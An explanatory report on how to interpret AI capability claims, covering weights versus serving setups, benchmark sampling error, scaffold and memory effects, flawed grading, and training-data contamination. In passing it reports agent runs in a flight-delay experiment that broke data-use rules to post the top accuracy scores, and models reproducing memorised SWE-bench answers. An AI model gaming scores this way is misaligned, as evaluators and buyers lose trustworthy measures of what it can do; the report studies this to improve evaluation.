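# Evidence for AI capability claims: benchmarks, hosted APIs, evaluator access and fixed weights

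## What can a claim about an AI model's capability mean, and what evidence is there for it?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Its behaviour comes mostly from its weights, a very large collection of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. After training, the developer can store the weights in a file. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model. Others keep the file on their own computers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which programs exchange messages. Customers of a hosted API like this send requests and get answers but never receive the weights.

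Companies, buyers and governments act on claims about what AI models can do, and the evidence for these claims comes in a few forms. Developers publish their models' scores on dozens of benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with scoring rules. Outsiders can run their own tests through a hosted API. A few evaluators get special access from the developer, often before release. When the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can experiment on them directly.

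The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". People tend to omit those conditions when they repeat a claim. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, gives the example of a school-software buyer who hears that "AI shows promise in tutoring", when the study tested one model with one level of API access and one way of prompting. By the audit's estimate, 52.5% of the abstracts make a claim about AI as a whole. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) proposes asking which claim a measurement supports, under which conditions and with what assumptions, which takes some knowledge of what happens between the test question and the model's answer.

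### How a request becomes an answer

Suppose a shop's software crashes whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe, and a programmer asks a hosted model to fix the bug. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin describe most of the steps that follow.

1. The programmer's software sends the request to the provider's API. It contains a description of the crash, the faulty code and perhaps a few settings.
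2. The provider's computers prepare the request. They may run a filter that looks for forbidden requests, choose which of several models will handle this one, and put the provider's own instructions (the system prompt) in front of the programmer's text.
3. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary.
4. The computer combines the list of tokens with the weights in a long calculation. The result is one number for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher number marks a likelier next token.
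5. The serving software turns these numbers into probabilities and draws one token. If zᵢ is the number for token i, its probability is exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). The setting T, the temperature, controls how much chance enters: close to zero, the top-scoring token nearly always wins.
6. The software adds the new token to the end of the list and returns to step 4, until the answer is complete.
7. The provider turns the tokens back into text, may run another filter over the result, and sends it to the programmer.

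A simple chat ends there, but much bug-fixing now runs through a scaffold, software that operates a model as an agent by giving it tools and feeding the results back to it. The scaffold puts the proposed fix into the shop's code, runs the code, and sends any error message to the API as a new request. It may repeat this loop many times before the programmer sees anything.

The weights are used only in step 4. Harding and Sharadin draw the boundary of "the model" there, defining it as the weights plus the architecture (the layout of the calculation). They treat the tokenizer, the drawing of tokens, the filters and the inserted prompts as background conditions. They regard this definition as a convention, chosen because it fits how researchers work. Their rule of thumb is that a feature that stays the same across every evaluation may as well count as part of the model, and they allow that a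 sufficiently elaborate scaffold creates a new model.

The serving configuration is everything around the weights on the provider's side: system prompt, filters, routing between models, software, hardware and numerical precision. Precision is how finely the computer stores each weight, and providers can round the weights to save memory, which is called quantisation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that two providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for reasons that include quantisation and the length of text each accepts. Even at temperature zero, the same request can produce different answers, partly because of how the provider groups requests into batches.

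The evaluator chooses the test setup, which consists of the wording of the prompt, the scaffold and its tools, the computing resources, the limits on time or attempts, and the scoring. Some settings, such as temperature, belong to the test setup if the API lets the caller choose them and to the serving configuration if the provider fixes them. Someone who runs downloaded weights is their own provider and has to choose the serving configuration as well.

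### Three claims about fixing a bug

The claim "This model can fix software bugs" might be about the model, about the service or, when it comes with an explanation of why, about a cause.

As a claim about capability, the sentence describes what the model can do when it is well prompted, well equipped and trying. Harding and Sharadin define "trying" in a way that an evaluator can check. On their analysis, a model has a capability if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. To find out what an output was directed at, the evaluator changes the input and checks that the answer changes only when the change matters to the task. For example, if the evaluator moves the apostrophe fault to a different line, the repair should move with it, but rewording the complaint should not affect the repair. A model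 that reproduces a memorised patch will fail when the fault moves, so its earlier success was a coincidence and is little evidence that it can fix bugs. The evaluator also leaves refusals out of the count, since their output was not directed at fixing anything.

Harding and Sharadin's definition is generous, because one good set of conditions is enough, however many bad ones there are. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a capability is present when average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline and holds up under small rewordings. If a model repairs bugs reliably after a week of careful prompt-writing but botches them when an ordinary user asks, Harding and Sharadin would credit it with the capability. Its average performance over ordinary prompts might not be significantly above the baseline, and *The Master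 Key Hypothesis* would then class the ability as latent (prompting or steering can bring it out) rather than absent (only further training could supply it). The generous definition suits questions about risk, where it matters whether anyone could get the model to do the task. It also requires testers to work hard to find the good conditions, which evaluators call elicitation.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge limits to their test. It cannot separate two explanations that predict the same outputs in every case. For some tasks, there may be no clearly irrelevant change to make. If a model "tries" on only a handful of the questions, getting all of those right is weak support for a broad claim.

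Delivered performance is what a user gets from the system as served, including its refusals, filters and substitutions. If the faulty code is in the shop's password checker and a filter mistakes the request for a hacking attempt, the programmer gets no fix, even if the weights could have produced one. Harding and Sharadin consider the extreme case of a filter that blocks every output of some harmful kind. They conclude that the filter masks the model's general ability without removing it, so the model lacks only the "deployment-specific" ability.

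Two services can behave differently even when they use identical weights. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) imagine two medical advice systems built on the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first response. The other makes the model ask for the patient's history, medications and allergies before answering. An evaluator who studied only the weights could not tell which system a clinic had bought. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) goes further and recommends the deployed configuration, including prompts, tools and memory, as the unit of analysis for capability evaluation in general. That is sound advice for a clinic or software firm choosing a service, but it is less helpful for assessing what a thief could do with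 stolen weights, because the provider's filters would no longer apply.

A causal claim states that some change made the model better at the task. A company might announce that extra training on code repair taught its new version to fix more bugs, and cite a higher score as support. If the company also used a better scaffold or allowed more attempts when testing the new version, the gain may have come from those changes instead. To support its claim, the company needs a comparison in which only the training differs. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) makes the general point that a single score for a model and scaffold together is not a measurement of the model, and that anyone using such a score to restrict, buy or certify something needs to know which component it is being attributed to.

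People arguing about AI easily move from one of these claims to another because the same score appears in all of them. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, lists the steps usually needed to get from a benchmark result to a consequential conclusion. Someone generalises the result to further cases, reads it as evidence of capability, extends it to new tasks, applies it to another system or site, and adds assumptions about human review and what happens afterwards. Each step needs its own support. Even two good studies may not support a conclusion together if the benchmark covers one version of a model, the field study covers a different product, and no evidence links them.

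### A notation for scores

Let Y(w, s, h, q) be the average score, over many runs, that a model with weights w gets on test questions q under serving configuration s and test setup h. If q is a set of 100 faulty programs, the score for each run might be the number of working repairs. Y is an average because tokens are drawn at random, so two runs with the same w, s, h and q can get different scores.

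Vishwarupe and colleagues use a similar formula, B = f(M, S, C), in which deployed behaviour B depends on the weights M, the scaffolding S and the deployment context C, such as who the users are and who oversees them. Their S covers prompts, memory and tools, whoever supplies them. Separating the provider's part (s) from the evaluator's part (h) helps in judging evidence, because an outsider controls h but often cannot see s.

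Each of the three claims now corresponds to its own estimand, the exact quantity that a test is meant to estimate:

- **Capability:** the highest value of Y(w, s, h, q) over all reasonable choices of s and h, with q representing the task. "Reasonable" has to exclude setups that hand over the answer.
- **Delivered performance:** Y(w, s, h, q) with s as the provider actually serves it, and with h and q matching how users work and what they ask.
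- **Causal effect of new weights:** Y(w₁, s, h, q) − Y(w₀, s, h, q), where w₀ are the old weights, w₁ the new ones, and s, h and q stay the same. For the effect of a new scaffold, h changes and w stays put.

Invented numbers show how far apart these can be. Suppose the old weights repair 50 of the 100 programs in a plain chat, and 70 with a scaffold that runs the code. Most customers use the plain chat on similar bugs, and a filter blocks some of their requests, so they get 45. The company then releases new weights and reports 80, obtained with the scaffold. The new weights added 10 with the scaffold, but comparing 80 with the old plain-chat figure of 50 would make it look as if better training had added 30. In the plain chat, the new weights might have added 25, or nothing, because the effect of a change in w can depend on s and h.

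The old weights' capability is at least 70, and a better scaffold might have shown 85. Unless luck or memorised answers raised the score, a single test sets only a lower bound on capability. This is one reason it is hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous, a difficulty the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

### What an outsider can see and hold constant

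The sources of evidence differ in how much of w, s, h and q they open to someone outside the company.

| Evidence | Weights (w) | Serving configuration (s) | Test setup (h) | Questions (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published benchmark score | Name only | Usually hidden | Whatever the publisher describes | Visible if the benchmark is public |
| Own test through a hosted API | Hidden; constant only on the provider's word | Mostly hidden | Visible and constant | Visible and constant |
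| Test with special access | Depends on the agreement | Partly visible; the provider may switch filters off | Visible and constant | Visible and constant |
| Experiment on downloaded weights | Visible and constant | Visible and constant, but the evaluator's own | Visible and constant | Visible and constant |

"The provider's word" is usually a snapshot, a dated model name that the provider presents as a fixed version. The customer cannot inspect the file behind the name. Downloaded weights avoid this problem because anyone can keep the same file and run it again. However, s is then the evaluator's own, and the score may not match what any commercial service delivers. A faulty setting may also make the score wrong. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that evaluators who host models themselves are at particular risk of running a degraded copy this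 way, and advises them to check early results against published ones.

Special access comes in degrees, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes using terms from software testing. Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability of each possible token or some intermediate numbers in the calculation. White-box access gives access to all the internals, including the weights, and lets the evaluator train the model further. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents and other information about training and deployment, such as data, code and the developer's own test results. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines graded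 access levels by the depth of model access and the information that comes with it, and treats the time allowed as a further variable.

An ordinary API customer has black-box access, or limited grey-box access if the API returns token probabilities. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box access does not let an evaluator study a filter separately from the model behind it. The programmer whose password checker stays broken sees a low Y and cannot tell whether w or s is responsible. The provider could resolve this by describing the filter, which would be a form of outside-the-box access, or by switching it off for a test. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access, though often with little outside-the-box information. If the developer publishes the weights but keeps the training data private, an evaluator can examine every weight and still not know whether the training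 data included the 100 faulty programs and their repairs.

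## What does a benchmark score measure besides the model?

A published benchmark score is one estimate of Y(w, s, h, q), but the headline usually names only the model, w. The score also depends on the choice of questions, the wording of the prompt, the scaffold, the computers, and the rules for what counts as a correct answer. Changing any of these can shift a score by several points, which is often the whole difference between rival models.

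Most measurements of these shifts come from three benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions with four options each. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from twelve open-source Python projects. For each one, the model receives a bug report and the project's code, and must edit the code so that it passes hidden tests. Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line and a task, such as compiling a program, and runs a grading script when the agent stops.

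### Questions, prompts and sampling error

Two evaluators can use different question sets under the same benchmark name. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of trouble with its infrastructure. Epoch AI's own runs use 484, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Epoch AI calculates that leaving out its 16 problems would change GPT-5 Mini's score only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

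Epoch AI compared four programs that people use to run GPQA-Diamond and found that each used a different prompt. One includes instructions to think step by step and to finish with the word "Answer" and a letter, while another contains little more than the question and the options. The programs' default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs with the same prompt and temperature varied about as much.

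With only 198 questions, a spread like that is unsurprising. Think of them as a sample from all the questions of the same kind that the benchmark's makers might have written. If a model would get a share p of all those questions right, its score on n of them has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 0.77 and n = 198, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23/198) ≈ 0.030, or 3 percentage points. About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the margin is about ±6 points and the interval runs from 71% to 83%. Every gpt-oss average falls inside this interval. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so a margin of ±1 point would require about 6,800 questions.

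Running the same questions again helps only in part. Let pᵢ be the model's chance of answering question i correctly, and K the number of runs. The variance of the average score is then

[Var(pᵢ) + mean(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/K] / n.

Running a model on each question more times reduces the error from random token sampling, but not the error from the choice of questions. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond, and its standard errors are still around 2 to 3 points. Two models tested on the same questions share some of the error from question choice, since an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Comparing them question by question is therefore more precise than checking whether their separate intervals overlap.

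### Scaffolds and reruns

GPQA-Diamond needs no scaffold because the model just answers the questions. On agent benchmarks, the scaffold (many papers call it a harness) matters more than any other part of the test setup, according to Epoch AI. Switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points, and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a similar difference on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, which its developer Anthropic sells.

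Scaffolds differ in the tools they offer and in how well a given model can use them. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes a scaffold that shows the model 100 lines of a file at a time and checks its edits for errors, which works better than plain command-line tools. The paper also reports that some models often failed tasks because they could not call the tools in Epoch AI's scaffold. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% with those tools, while its developer reported 57.6% with another scaffold.

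The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists six models both in their developer's own scaffold and in Terminus 2, a plain scaffold from the benchmark's makers.

| Model | Developer's scaffold | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% ± 2.2 | 78.2% ± 2.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% ± 2.0 | 80.4% ± 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% ± 2.5 | 74.6% ± 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% ± 2.9 | 70.3% ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% ± 2.7 | 66.1% ± 2.7 |
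| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% ± 2.7 | 74.4% ± 2.6 |

The developer's scaffold usually does a little better, but Gemini 3 Pro did eight points worse in Google's own.

Some of these gaps are small enough to be chance, because agents' scores vary a lot from one run to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation between runs could still exceed 1.5 points.

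One of their examples, a problem from the web framework Django, shows how a small early difference can grow into a different strategy. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run continued with a plan to search for a particular piece of code and the other with a plan to check Django's source. The first run looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the problem.

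The usual formula for planning an experiment gives the number of runs that a fair comparison needs. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs and δ the true difference between two agents. To have an 80% chance of detecting δ at the 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7σ²/δ²

runs of each agent. With σ = 1.5 points, a 2-point difference takes nine runs of each and a 1-point difference takes 36, which agrees with the table that Bjarnason and colleagues give. They report that most papers rely on a single run, so a claimed improvement of two or three points may be noise.

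What a model "can" do also depends on how repeated attempts are counted. In repeated runs with one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% matters to someone who can try repeatedly and recognise a good answer, and the 15.5% to someone who needs the agent to work every time.

The noise is worse for a company that tests agents on one job of its own, since there are no other tasks to average over. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six agent–model pairings 52 times. The typical variation within a pairing was larger than the whole spread between the six averages. Comparisons based on three runs of each favoured the weaker pairing 28% to 44% of the time. The authors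 estimate that reliably telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared scaffolds using reruns as a control, which earlier studies had mostly lacked. They ran seven models in three popular scaffolds. On the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified problems, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Four of the models also attempted a set of 447 problems, on which Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points between scaffolds in eight of twelve comparisons.

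Some pairings of model and scaffold showed large effects. The scaffold OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with the model Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because some of the model's replies hit a length limit and OpenCode did not let it continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest problems, OpenCode led one of its rivals by 14 points. The gap is even bigger in Bjarnason and colleagues' data, where Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other over ten runs each. Figures such as Epoch AI's 11 and 15 points are the largest gaps found for a given model, and a typical switch between two well-built scaffolds probably matters much less. But the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model, so nobody can correct a score by subtracting a standard amount for the scaffold.

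### Time, memory and Anthropic's experiment

Some score differences between scaffolds are due to time limits. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software* that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher on Terminal-Bench in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in Terminus 2. When they allowed up to 32 times the standard time, the gap closed. For GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. The main effect of Terminus 2 had been to slow the models down, and over half of all failed attempts in the study ended because time ran out.

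Memory and processing power can affect a score in the same way. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, traces a mismatch between Anthropic's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores and the official leaderboard to the way Anthropic's system enforced the benchmark's limits. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount to each container (the sealed-off virtual computer in which an agent works) and shut the container down as soon as it used more, while the leaderboard's system tolerated brief overruns. As many as 6% of tasks failed on Anthropic's system because of infrastructure errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

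Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap, using the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell at every step, from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the recommended amounts and 0.5% with no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under strict enforcement, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

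Raising the memory limit to three times the specification cut errors by nearly two-thirds, but the success rate stayed within the noise. The extra memory prevented crashes, mostly in attempts that would have failed anyway. Above three times, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes cannot explain the whole gain. Agents were now solving tasks with methods that the tighter limits had ruled out, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

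One task requires a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a standard collection of data-science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under tight limits the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has started writing its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. The memory limit therefore determines whether the test rewards economy or making use of whatever is available. Both are reasonable things to test, but a leaderboard that mixes scores from tight and generous limits is comparing measurements of different things.

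The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, five times the baseline memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction for several of its own models but did not test other companies' models rigorously. It advises benchmark makers to set a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher cut-off, and readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points until the setups are documented and matched.

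### Errors in the scoring

A scoring rule can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. On GPQA-Diamond, Epoch AI's scorer looks for a letter in a prescribed format. Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, averaged 15% over 16 runs, below the 25% expected from blind guessing, because it often got no credit for answers in the wrong format.

SWE-bench Verified checks each repair with tests that programmers wrote for their own repair, and these tests may reject a different repair that works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required one particular implementation. For example, the tests for one problem call a function named get_annotation, but that name is not in the problem description,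 so a sound repair fails if it uses any other name. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

OpenAI had picked out problems that its model found hard, so the 59.4% does not apply to the benchmark as a whole. But at least 82 of the 500 problems, about 16%, are flawed, well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated eight months earlier. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because of these flaws and partly because models had seen some of the answers in training.

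Scoring can err in a model's favour too. In the flight-delay experiment, ten of 312 runs broke the rules about which data the program could use, and those ten included the seven highest accuracy scores. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka caught them by inspecting the code from every run.

Careful review before release can still miss faulty tasks. The developers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 had people and AI models review its tasks and tried to cheat its tests before publishing it, but within months users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues combined those reports with records of past attempts, reviews by AI agents and fresh runs of each task's reference solution, and left the final decision on every repair to human maintainers. They found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, and some tasks had more than one. In 57% of the defective tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed.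 For example, one set of tests required a database file to stay identical down to the last byte, which the instructions had not mentioned. Changes to outside software or websites after release caused defects in 43%, and 29% had problems with their environment, such as too little memory or time.

The team repaired the tasks, released the result as Terminal-Bench 2.1, and ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points, though the two weakest agents scored lower. Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change on the repaired tasks. Their pass rates rose from 15% or less to over 50%, because the old tests had often rejected valid solutions. The agents' ranking barely changed. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order, and no agent moved more than three places.

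Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page shows GPT-6 Astra at 87.4% in September 2026, which leaves little room to distinguish strong models. Version 3.0, from July, has 74 harder tasks. Terminal-Bench reports that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are 4.9 points apart on version 2.1 and 12.7 on version 3.0, so the size of a lead depends heavily on the questions.

Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August, sets its resource limits by Anthropic's method and allows eight hours for every task. It also removes eight tasks and fixes nineteen. Users can now work out from the version number whether their old results still hold. If the first number changes, they must run the agents again. If the second changes, they can regrade stored work, and if only the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

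### How much of this do rankings survive?

If repairing almost a third of a benchmark leaves the ranking nearly intact, the faults may not matter much to someone who only wants to know which model is better. Rankings are probably stable because a faulty test or a tight memory limit usually affects every agent, so much of the error cancels in a difference such as Y(w₁, s, h, q) − Y(w₀, s, h, q).

It cancels only when both models take the test in the same setup, and companies that publish their own scores often use their own setups. A high rank correlation is also easier to get when the agents' scores are far apart, and the 19 agents in the audit scored from below 40% to far higher. Buyers tend to choose between agents with similar scores, whose order is less reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code rose three places after the repairs. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*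 reports that adding one search tool to an otherwise identical setup reversed the order of Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax 2.5 on SWE-bench Pro. A ranking also doesn't help a safety team decide whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold, since that depends on the score itself.

Epoch AI's tests provide some reassurance about the scores that developers publish. It compared published GPQA-Diamond scores with its own results for one leading model from each of eight developers and found no statistically significant differences. For example, OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

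This is good evidence against gross exaggeration, but the test could not have detected a modest one. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a gap had to reach roughly 4 to 6 points to be statistically significant. Larger gaps do occur. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, which Epoch AI attributes to different settings. GPQA-Diamond is also about as simple as a benchmark gets, with no scaffold, memory limit or time-consuming tools, so agreement on it is weak evidence that two laboratories would agree on an agent benchmark.

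### One scaffold for all, or the best for each?

Evaluators of agents have to decide whether to give every model the same scaffold or each model the one that suits it best. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the most advanced models can do.

A standard scaffold keeps h constant. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, ran every model in the same scaffold, Terminus 2, to make the comparison fair. But the same scaffold can suit one model and hinder another, as DeepSeek R1-0528's 33% shows. A score from a standard scaffold may therefore be a much looser lower bound on capability for some models than for others.

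Choosing the best scaffold for each model gives a closer estimate of its capability, but the estimate can be too high. Epoch AI warns that people who customise a scaffold for each model may tune it to the benchmark. Picking the highest of several noisy scores also inflates the result. If seven scaffolds were equally good and single runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest of the seven scores would exceed the true average by about 2 points.

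The remedy is to choose the scaffold on one set of tasks and measure the score on another. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten models and seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks. The raw gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 for the tenth. These gaps include some luck, because each combination was run only once per task. On fresh tasks, choosing a scaffold for each model raised the share of tasks completed in full by only 2.5 to 2.7 points over using one shared scaffold, and it barely changed the average score, which includes partial credit.

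For ordinary comparisons, using one good shared scaffold seems to do little harm on average. The main danger is that a particular model may work badly with the scaffold, especially when someone wants to conclude that the model lacks an ability. Epoch AI now publishes SWE-bench Verified results from its own simple scaffold alongside others from Claude Code and Codex. A major upgrade to its standard setup in February 2026 raised scores significantly, so Epoch AI retested key models and dropped the older results from its default graph.

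### Does the benchmark measure the ability in its name?

A benchmark score can be precise and correctly graded but still mislead if the questions have little to do with the ability people think it measures. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes competing accounts of what establishes it. In one, researchers check whether scores correlate with measures of other qualities as a theory predicts. In another, validity depends on the evidence and assumptions that connect a score to a particular interpretation or use.

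Developers are inconsistent about what their benchmarks measure. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that eleven developers highlighted in their 2025 model releases. LiveCodeBench, a popular benchmark, was designed to test coding, but only 53.7% of release announcements presented it that way. Others listed it under reasoning or agent skills, and one company changed its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". GPQA-Diamond, which Baack and colleagues class as a general knowledge and reasoning benchmark, is 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology.

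SWE-bench Verified has a similar problem when read as a test of software engineering. Brand and Denain point out that nearly half its problems come from Django, and that the benchmark's annotators expected about 90% of the problems to take an experienced engineer less than an hour each. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation nonprofit METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written repairs, without telling them whether a human or an AI had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of those, so METR adjusted for their strictness.

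After the adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was still about 24 points below the automated score, and they would have rejected roughly half the AI repairs that passed the tests. Some of the rejected repairs had poor style, some broke other code and some did not fix the bug. METR does not take this as proof of a limit on capability, because the 2024 and 2025 agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers would normally revise their work after review. A high score on SWE-bench Verified is better evidence that an agent can produce a repair that passes the tests than evidence that a project would accept it unchanged.

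## How much of a score comes from having seen the test?

A model can also pass a test because its training data contained the questions, answers or close variants, a problem called contamination. SWE-bench Verified is especially prone to contamination because its problems come from public projects whose code many developers train on. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem in the benchmark, adapting its approach over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original repair, or exact details of the problem statement, for some problems.

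Parts of the test were in the training data. OpenAI gives no figure for how much this raised scores, but it reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the problem statement does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. If memory explains all 31 successes, it added about 6 percentage points to the score on the 500-problem test, and it may have helped with other problems too.

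In the notation for scores, the effect of exposure is Y(w₁, s, h, q) − Y(w₀, s, h, q), where w₁ are the model's actual weights and w₀ are those of a twin given the same training without the test. Training a twin of a leading model would cost about as much as training the original, so most research has gone into detecting exposure instead. But we can infer little about the effect from exposure alone, because a model may have read a question once and kept nothing useful, or memorised a question it could have solved anyway.

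### Searching the training data

Someone who has the training data can search it for the test questions. The usual filters look for shared strings, such as 13 consecutive words (used for GPT-3) or 50 consecutive characters (used for GPT-4), so they miss reworded questions.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for texts that matched test problems in meaning. They converted about 260 gigabytes of the data into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar content. For each test problem, they had an AI model judge whether learning to solve any of the nearest training items would be enough to solve the test problem. They found these "semantic duplicates" for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the competition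 problems in CodeForces. No published filter that they tried would have removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

This kind of search can flag ordinary study material as leakage. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate is a documented function that does so. Any programming course might include the same exercise. Whether that counts as contamination depends on the claim the score is supposed to support. Having practised the exercise undermines the claim that a model can solve unfamiliar problems, but not the claim that it can write basic Python.

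Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data for test questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public information, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models.

### Token probabilities

With grey-box access, a tester can see the probability the model assigns to each token of a test question. Training on a passage raises the probabilities of its tokens, so an unusually high average suggests that the question was in the training data. But a simple or formulaic passage gets a high average even if it was not in the training data.

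In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) tested ways to detect whether a model had trained on a dataset, using eleven open models with known training data. They calculated the chance that a dataset the model had trained on would score higher than one it had not, which would be 0.5 by guessing. Scoring datasets by average probability gave 0.585. Adjusting for how well ordinary compression software shrinks the text, a rough measure of its predictability, raised this to 0.759.

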